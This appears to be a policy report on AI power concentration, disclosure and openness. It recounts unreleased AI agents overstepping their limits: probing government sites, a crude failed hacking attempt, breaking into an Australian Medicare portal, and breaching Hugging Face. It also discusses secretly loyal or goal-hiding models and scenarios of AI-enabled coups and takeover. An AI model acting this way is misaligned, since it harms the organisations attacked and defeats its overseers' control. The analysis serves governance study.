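The research lab Transluce conducted its own investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It traced similar activity on a Department of Education website, including a crude, failed hacking attempt, to 17 June. The agents appear to have come from OpenAI and to have been looking up the answer to a test question, not following an instruction to hack. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

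OpenAI did not give the date it first noticed the activity on government websites, and accounts differ on who discovered it. Huamani and Burke write that the company found the activity during its own review and that Transluce supplied new details about some of it. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) credits Transluce with the discovery.

Either way, the case suggests that an unreleased system can leave evidence outside the company. These agents had internet access, and some of their requests passed through a Portuguese web archive, where researchers later found them. But the evidence was incomplete and took months to come to light, and some of the activity could not be attributed with confidence. Transluce would have found nothing if the agents had worked only on the company's own computers.

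An Australian case shows the difference between the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it takes to report it. According to Görgen, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but OpenAI could have shortened the second only by deciding to tell the government sooner. OpenAI had also kept other agent activity quiet for months. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that its agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year. They noted that this fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

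OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they breached Hugging Face in July, according to its own technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Görgen cites a New York Times report that some employees had told managers months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests, and were told that the tests had to keep up with the release schedule. METR had employees like these in mind when it asked for stronger whistleblower protection.

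Secrecy is only part of the problem in these cases, since a company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed. Outsiders can also help detect incidents. Transluce knew things about the agents' activity that OpenAI did not, and might have found them sooner with access to the company's logs.

### Which information do the reasons for secrecy cover?

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR, which generally favours more openness, also accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it a little protection from theft.

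These reasons are strongest for a model's weights and for working instructions for an attack. Publishing either could cause irreversible harm, and outsiders can oversee a company without copies of them.

Training methods are a harder case. McCandlish argued that the details Anthropic removed from METR's assessment could show other laboratories how to go faster. That would hurt Anthropic's business, but people who fear rapid AI progress also have reason to keep such details from spreading. This justifies hiding them from competitors, and therefore from the public. It is a much weaker reason to hide them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, since medicines regulators routinely read companies' trade secrets. Sharing them with a regulator would give thieves another target, so the regulator would need good security.

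A company has less reason to hide how capable an internal model is, when staff began using it, or whether it has crossed one of the company's own safety thresholds, because a rival cannot build a model from a date or a test score. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding that progress had roughly doubled, so it can hardly have needed to leave a similar statement out of its August report to protect its methods. METR compares disclosing dangerous capabilities to disclosing software flaws, which researchers often keep quiet until they are fixed. That would justify a delay in telling the public, but seldom in telling the government.

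The reasons for secrecy don't justify withholding an incident from the organisation it affected. A website's owner needs to know about a break-in to check for damage, and the developer can disclose it without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

In practice, the developer decides which reason for withholding information applies. A reader of METR's assessment cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor or merely embarrassed Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts the cuts as a condition of getting the investigation at all, but suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version.

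## Could a leading developer, or someone who controls it, gain power over governments?

In the strongest form of the concern about concentrated AI, a developer, or the person in charge of it, takes over the state or becomes powerful enough to ignore its orders, such as subpoenas, without being punished. Nobody has done this, and it would require far more capable AI than any developer has shown. The argument for worrying about it has several steps, some much weaker than others.

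### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this dependence spreads power through society, because any of these people can refuse. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but the two refusals, which AI systems in the same jobs might not have made, helped to turn the dismissal into a public scandal.

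A small force can carry out a coup, but only if the rest of the army stands aside. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with AI might therefore need only a small obedient force, not a replacement for the whole army, provided that nobody else intervened.

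Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that beats the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. They also expect there to be many such systems. Epoch AI projects that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the company's computing power by these estimates gives between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, each able to work day and night. The calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does. But even at the low end, one company would have about as many workers as a large national army has soldiers.

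### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is "singular" loyalty, in which AI systems in an important institution obey one person or a small group. An army rushing to match a rival might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. The designers need not intend a coup. Rules for when a soldier should refuse an order are hard to write in advance, and an AI system may know too little about outside events to judge whether an order is legal.

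An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. According to one paper, the head of an AI company is the person most likely to benefit from one. Suppose a chief executive tells the company's research models to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually one of them controls military drones. The army could test the drones carefully and still miss the hidden loyalty, because the manipulation happened long before it bought them.

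Researchers had already trained models to hide their goals until they could act on them, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. Subtler deception would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might have revealed it. Automated AI research would remove the need for those people. Detection may also improve, especially for auditors who can examine the training data, so much depends on how much access developers allow. METR, for instance, did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models when it investigated the company in 2026.

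Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the AI most useful for seizing power. This may happen because one company pulls ahead of the others, or because executives within a company keep dangerous abilities to themselves or replace the researchers who would have used the best model. Loyal or secretly loyal systems threaten a state only after its ministries or armed forces have adopted them. Exclusive access can be dangerous even without such adoption, because the people who have it could develop new weapons or get expert help with a conventional coup.

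The risk factors also reinforce one another. For example, an executive with sole use of the best research model could insert a hidden loyalty that nobody else could find. Davidson and colleagues argue that the possibility of leaders seizing power this way is serious enough to guard against without knowing how many would want to, and they make no claim about the number.

### From a short lead to power over a state

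Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects people to need AI to protect themselves from fraud, propaganda or armed drones that others run with AI, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals in cars. This dependence is easier to manage while several companies sell similar systems, since a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

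Automated AI research could end that balance. If AI greatly speeds up research, the first company to benefit makes much more progress during the months its rivals need to catch up. Its lead might grow until neither human institutions nor any other company's AI could defend against its systems, and governments would then have to rely on that same company's AI for protection.

Cotra describes two ways the company could turn this lead into power. It could sell its system to the police and the army, which would come to depend on it. If the company had trained the system to follow the chief executive instead of the chain of command, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the army.

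AI research would have to speed up far more than it is known to have done so far. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that gives a 40% chance of three years' progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, which is nine times the normal pace. They liken the resulting gap to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At that pace, a company that automated its research three months before its rivals would make 27 months of ordinary progress before they did the same. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, a three-month head start is worth only six months of ordinary progress. However, people still directed much of the research that METR studied, and the pace could rise quickly once they no longer do.

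Even a company with a huge lead in software would need to turn it into physical force to overpower a government. In one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a company automates its own work, raises trillions of dollars and builds a vast network of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones, which attack key officials. But the government can see the factories going up, so it has time to act before the drones exist. Hacking an army's robots would be quicker and easier to hide, but it would work only if autonomous machines already made up a large part of the army's fighting power. The argument that a company could overpower a government therefore looks weakest where it assumes that a digital lead can be turned into physical power.

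Keeping several companies equally advanced would prevent the problem, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tight race leaves less time to make AI safe. Cotra is more interested in two rules. The first would require a company to put any model it uses internally on sale to everyone. The second would require it to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. Someone outside the company would have to verify compliance with both rules.

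Selling every internal model would shrink the internal–external gap, but it might not stop a company from becoming dominant. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay in a newsletter on AI governance, gives the example of a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Training models to obey the law also leaves unclear what they should do in a constitutional crisis, when, as Davidson and colleagues point out, different authorities may disagree about what is legal.

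### Why a company must get past its own government

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that control of the future falls to a group of fewer than 25 people. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 12% (0.5 × 23%), plus any chance of it happening if either assumption fails.

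The condition about alignment matters because an AI system that reliably obeys whoever controls it will also obey a usurper. If alignment fails, a usurper may gain power with AI's help and then lose it to the AI.

Routes led by the head of a company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Most of the total comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

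All these figures are one author's judgements. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. The reasoning is more useful than the numbers. According to nonplus, the figure for company heads is low chiefly because the company's home government can notice that the company is growing too strong and can intervene.

A frontier developer needs data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and are hard to hide, and it depends on suppliers that governments can put under pressure. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. No company is close to matching a large state economically. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the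 subject from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that none earns as much as 1% of global GDP.

However, the state can stop a company only if officials notice the danger, want to act and do so in time. They can see how big a data centre is but not how capable the models inside it are. The low estimate for company heads therefore depends partly on information that developers can withhold.

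Governments could also find it difficult to act in time. Davidson and colleagues point out that competition lawsuits often take years, that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company does nothing anti-competitive, and that a rich company can delay new laws. If AI research ran at nine times its normal pace, a company could make 18 years of ordinary progress during a two-year lawsuit.

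A government that has the means to restrain AI companies may also prefer to leave them alone. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen, a critic of the agreement, writes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. Congress or a later president could still impose stricter rules.

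A head of government may want a leading AI company's help. Heads of government have legal authority and control an army and police force, but they depend on people who can refuse orders. The company has none of these powers, but it has AI. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power in the United States, and that AI eliminates those constraints. Concentration makes a partnership easier to arrange, because a president would need to persuade or force only one or two chief executives.

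Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks governments are much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than to be overpowered by them. Nationalisation would end the threat from a private company, but it could give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to merge frontier development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's hidden loyalties or software flaws could affect the whole army.

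A developer could pose a governance risk with far less power than it would need to control the future. A company that merely became too useful for its government to regulate would not count towards the 23%.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. For risks within their expertise, the experts estimated the likelihood by 2030 of each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

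The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the results for the four risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with practical efforts |
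|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The differences in severity are too small to make the ranking meaningful, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The experts thought practical efforts would cut the danger from an AI race by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When the researchers asked the whole panel for its three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

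The 18% refers to power centralisation, which Saeri and colleagues defined as a concentration of power and resources, especially among those with powerful AI, that leads to unfair benefits and greater inequality. It shouldn't be read as the chance of a coup, since an expert could have been thinking of a large financial loss. The figure also doesn't confirm the 23% from nonplus, which concerns a different event over a much longer period.

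Governance failure was a separate risk in the study. In the scenario with practical efforts, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%. Governance failure was not among those five, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%. The panel gave AI developers and public bodies the main responsibility for dealing with most of the risks, and judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues observe that other dangerous industries close this gap between responsibility and vulnerability with binding standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI. If power centralisation weakens public bodies, they will also be less able to deal with the other risks the panel assigned to them.

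Saeri and colleagues present the figures as expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies when they imagined practical efforts. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of 1 million.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

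People could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. A government that lives on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens working and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI companies paid for the state, the government would have less reason to care about citizens and more reason to please the companies. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by natural resources become less accountable to their people.

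Kulveit and colleagues add that one loss can lead to another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of that money to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Leaders who resist lose out to competitors who do not.

This process could happen with many developers, since fifty competing companies could replace human labour as thoroughly as one, and perhaps faster. Concentration matters more for the government's bargaining position. A government may not dare to offend a single company that provides much of its revenue, but it can risk offending one of fifty that together provide the same share.

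### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview?

A developer can already hold a milder form of power by deciding who may use a system that others need for their protection. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. Those organisations could use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. A system that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and giving it to defenders first lets them repair the flaws before attackers have anything similar. This arrangement is an early case of the dependence Cotra describes, in which people need AI to protect themselves from AI.

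Anthropic made this decision as a private company, and no organisation had a right to be on its list. A hospital not on the list had to hope its software suppliers were, or protect itself with weaker tools. A health ministry makes a similar choice when it decides who gets a scarce vaccine first, but voters can remove the government responsible, and in many countries a court can review the decision.

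The alternatives to Project Glasswing were probably worse. Selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have given it to attackers too, and keeping it inside Anthropic would have helped nobody else fix their software. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI with several independent parties so that no small group has it to itself. Project Glasswing did this to some extent, although Anthropic chose the parties. Cotra's rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would have forced Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to everyone once its own staff were using it, unless the rule made an exception for dangerous abilities. With such an exception, a company that could decide for itself which abilities were dangerous could avoid the rule whenever it liked.

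Anthropic had limited power over the organisations it did not give access to Mythos Preview because they had a reasonable substitute. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks but better at hacking puzzles. If Anthropic had been years ahead instead of months, there would have been no such substitute, and governments might have had to ask the company for access.

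## Would spreading the capability more widely be safer?

If a government might one day depend on a single company for its protection, an obvious remedy is to give many organisations the same technology. OpenAI began with this idea when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Within days, critics raised objections that people still make.

### OpenAI's case for many AIs

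OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the founding statement quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*.

Musk and Altman explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's software to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that everyone would be able to use it, not "just Google". Levy asked whether OpenAI would then be helping a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that society survives bad people because the good majority contains them, and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

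In an interview with Altman, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Musk also argued that even a well-meaning owner of a uniquely powerful AI might have it stolen by a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency. He called wide access the best alternative available, and said that someone else might think of a better one.

Both men assumed that owners would be able to control their AIs, and that defenders with equally good AI could stop an attacker.

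### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Six days after Levy's interview appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, attacked the assumption about control. Alexander thought a Dr. Evil who could control a superhuman AI would be a comparatively good outcome. He thought it more likely that someone would rush to build an AI that nobody could control.

Alexander imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and tests each system for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and works faster. The best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and give her a lead long enough to finish the testing. But if Dr. Good publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral, or whoever is least careful, can download it, skip the tests and finish first.

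The argument depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in about a month. The other is that the control problem, making an AI do what its designers intend, is difficult. Google can correct its map software when it directs someone off a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan to publish its research made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed controllable. But he thought the plan would bring little benefit in that case, because governments would have time to regulate a dominant company or break it up. If progress were so fast that a company's AI could defeat an army before officials reacted, he thought publishing the research would also arm people who wanted to do harm.

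AI progress could fall between those two cases, too fast for a competition lawsuit that takes years but too slow for a hard takeoff. So far progress has been gradual, and several companies have stayed within months of one another, which is closer to the conditions under which Alexander thought OpenAI's plan made sense. But the control problem remains unsolved, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly struggled to contain some unreleased models.

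Published code saves a careless rival like Dr. Amoral some research, but training a frontier model still takes an enormous number of chips. The developer of an open-weight model has already done that training. How much openness helps such a rival therefore depends on whether the developer publishes only code or also the weights.

### How OpenAI's practice changed

OpenAI became less open as its models improved. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because of concern about misuse, then released the model in stages until November. The same year it set up a company that could take investors' money. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

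In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI still offers some open-weight models, such as the small gpt-oss-20b. But GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, its newest model on the online marketplace OpenRouter in early December, is closed, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026).

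In 2015 Altman told Levy that OpenAI could concentrate on what was best for humanity because it had no shareholders to enrich. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The fact that OpenAI came to publish less doesn't prove that its founding argument was wrong, because it could have done so either to protect its profits or to prevent misuse.

### What exactly would a developer share?

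In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published what seems to be the first academic analysis of this question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguishes several things a developer might share and asks how sharing each would affect the control problem and what he calls the political problem of getting the people who control very advanced AI to use it for the common good.

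| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scientific findings | Anyone can use them cheaply, and a monopoly becomes less likely | Rivals catch up, which leaves less time for safety |
| Data | Much the same as for code | Much the same as for code, plus a threat to users' privacy |
| Safety methods | Other developers' systems become safer | Little, unless the methods also reveal how to build better AI |
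| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Trust grows, and projects with widely shared aims gain support | No general objection |

The hardest choice is whether to share code and science. Suppose a developer has an otherwise finished AI and needs another six months to build and test its controls. A developer with a year's lead can take that time, but one with a month's lead could do so only by letting a less careful competitor go first. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Sharing code shortens the lead and adds competitors, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

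Openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom takes this benefit seriously but concludes that sharing code and science near the end of the AI race would probably increase the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He adds that someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably prefer more openness, because it may bring the benefits sooner and spread them more widely.

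Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would restrain a bad one. If their developers all started from the same published code, the AIs might share the same flaw and fail together. They might also have no interest in protecting people. Competition among humans in prehistory did not save the other human species. Altman's comparison with human society leaves out the police and the courts. Bostrom questions how long a balance among AIs would last without a state strong enough to regulate them.

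In 2016 Bostrom considered computing power fairly widely distributed, but five American companies now own most of the world's AI computing power. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power gains the advantage. Publishing algorithms would therefore do less to spread the ability to build frontier models than OpenAI's founders hoped, though publishing weights would still let many more people use those models.

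A laboratory might avoid the trade-off by publishing freely while AI is weak and stopping when it becomes dangerous. Bostrom saw the drawback that nobody can rely on a laboratory's promise to share the most valuable technology if it can stop publishing whenever it likes. OpenAI's later history fits this description well.

Openness can also make AI safer, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about safety than about capability. They can see at once when a model writes bad code, but their tests may never reveal a rare and dangerous fault. Outsiders with less at stake may be better judges of safety. In the 2017 *Global Policy* version of the paper, Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety work and supervise the developer's plans and goals. This would reduce the information asymmetry without giving competitors the code.

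### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the worry about races in a mathematical model where n teams each try to build the first very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
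- Each team's score is c − s. The highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

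Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each can gain by being slightly less safe. By lowering its safety by 0.01, a team raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 1 point, so the team gains about 0.0067 points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut their precautions.

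They stop at a safety level of 0.75. Winning is now worth only 0.75 points, because the winner's AI might fail. Another cut of 0.01 would gain 0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005 points and cost 0.005, so neither team benefits from going further. The general formula for teams that know nobody's capability is:

safety = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here the chance of disaster is 25%. Both teams would be better off if they agreed to be completely safe, because each would still win half the time and no win would end in disaster.

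The following results come from putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ = 1.5 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Knowledge raises the risk because weak teams learn that they are weak and choose less safety to compensate. With two teams and e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, and one with 0.6 chooses 0.3. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its average safety is 0.5.

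When everyone's capability is public, the leader only needs to stay ahead of the second team. With e = 1, its safety equals its lead, so a leader 0.2 ahead takes an 80% risk of disaster, while one at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. This result is the mathematical argument for letting one developer get far ahead.

More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. If e = 0.5, µ = 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

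The effect of telling rivals about one another also varies. In the first column of the table it raises the risk by only two percentage points, but with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk rises from 8% to 23%. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to hide their progress from competitors, though not from a regulator who keeps it confidential.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The model's main assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI effective at all. Customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files, for example. Competition would encourage this kind of safety work, but probably not testing for rare disasters, because a customer may never notice whether a company has done it.

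The same reader suggested adding a government regulator, which would change the result because the danger in the model comes from competition without enforceable rules. If a regulator could force every team to choose s = 1, the most capable team would win and the risk would be zero, however many teams took part.

In the model, the race also ends with the first AI. Real competition has had no such end point so far, and a company that releases the best AI system usually loses its lead within about half a year. Companies therefore have less reason to risk everything to be first, although automated AI research could restore that incentive.

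Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the teams know how dangerous their own systems are. The model includes no team that believes its safety level is 0.9 when it is 0.5, and no outside tester who could correct it. It also treats every AI that works as a success for the world, even if it makes its owner a dictator. The model can therefore support the claim that a crowded race makes accidents more likely, but it can't be used to compare the danger of accidents with the danger of a monopoly.

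### Would more researchers find more errors?

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, starts from the mistakes that developers fail to notice. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many talented people could challenge assumptions and find faults. But universities can hardly use the most advanced AI systems, even though the systems grew out of university research, and scientists who want to work on them usually have to join one of a few secretive companies.

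Konwinski also gives an example of how a company can use its control over access. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its product could give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems, without telling them. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it. A researcher who received the worse answers might also have published false conclusions about the model.

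Outsiders have found errors without a developer publishing its weights, as METR did in Anthropic's risk reports and Transluce did with OpenAI's agents. But they can't do some research, such as changing a model's internal parts to see what happens, unless they have the weights or a company runs the experiments for them.

Konwinski, who doesn't call for openness regardless of the consequences, proposes a research commons. This institution, supported by governments, philanthropists and companies, would give scientists large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He accepts that its budget could not match those of the largest companies, and hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to ideas the companies have overlooked.

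If the commons trained its own models on its small budget, they would be weaker than the companies' models, and its researchers could miss faults that appear only in the strongest ones. To find those faults, it would need access to the companies' models, which the companies could refuse. If the commons did catch up, it would be one more team in the race model. It would be most useful for safety if its researchers examined leading models instead of trying to beat them.

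### When attack is easier than defence

Both Altman's hope and Konwinski's proposal look worse if one attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent. Bostrom's example is a cheap microorganism that devastates the natural environment and is too expensive for anyone to protect against. If enough people can make it, someone eventually will, by accident or on purpose.

The danger could grow quickly with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of such a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release that year is then about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with 1,000. The other holders cannot undo a release, however well they behave.

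Computer security is less one-sided, because defenders who get powerful AI early enough, as under Project Glasswing, can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But repairs take time, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cheaper and more sophisticated attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure.

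The case for limiting the capability to a few holders is strongest when a short delay gives defenders time to finish a specific repair. It is harder to accept when no repair is possible. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so if a single misuse would be catastrophic, someone would have to stop everybody else from ever building the technology. That would take the power to inspect and shut down data centres anywhere in the world. Whoever had this power would be very difficult to resist, and the few holders might misuse the technology themselves.

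Another possibility is to release a model widely without its most dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

Moonshot's removal of the material doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, instead of 57.5, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary skill at programming and solving problems, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. The model seems to have lost little other ability, since it came close to the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's general index.

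Defenders who use the filtered model lose the same hacking capability as attackers. Because the weights are public, an attacker can train the model further on the material that was filtered out. Filtering takes few resources and is worth doing, but this test's results give no reason to treat an open-weight model as harmless.

### When is secrecy justified? The dispute over cryptography

In late 2026, AI developers and the US government had to decide what to do with knowledge about cryptography that was dangerous to publish. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. Much of it depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and anyone who found a fast solution could read the messages. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which its designers expect to be hard even for a quantum computer.

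At first, Anthropic published what its models found. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old cryptography and attacks on the proposed replacements would show which ones deserved trust.

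The later discoveries did affect cryptography in use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

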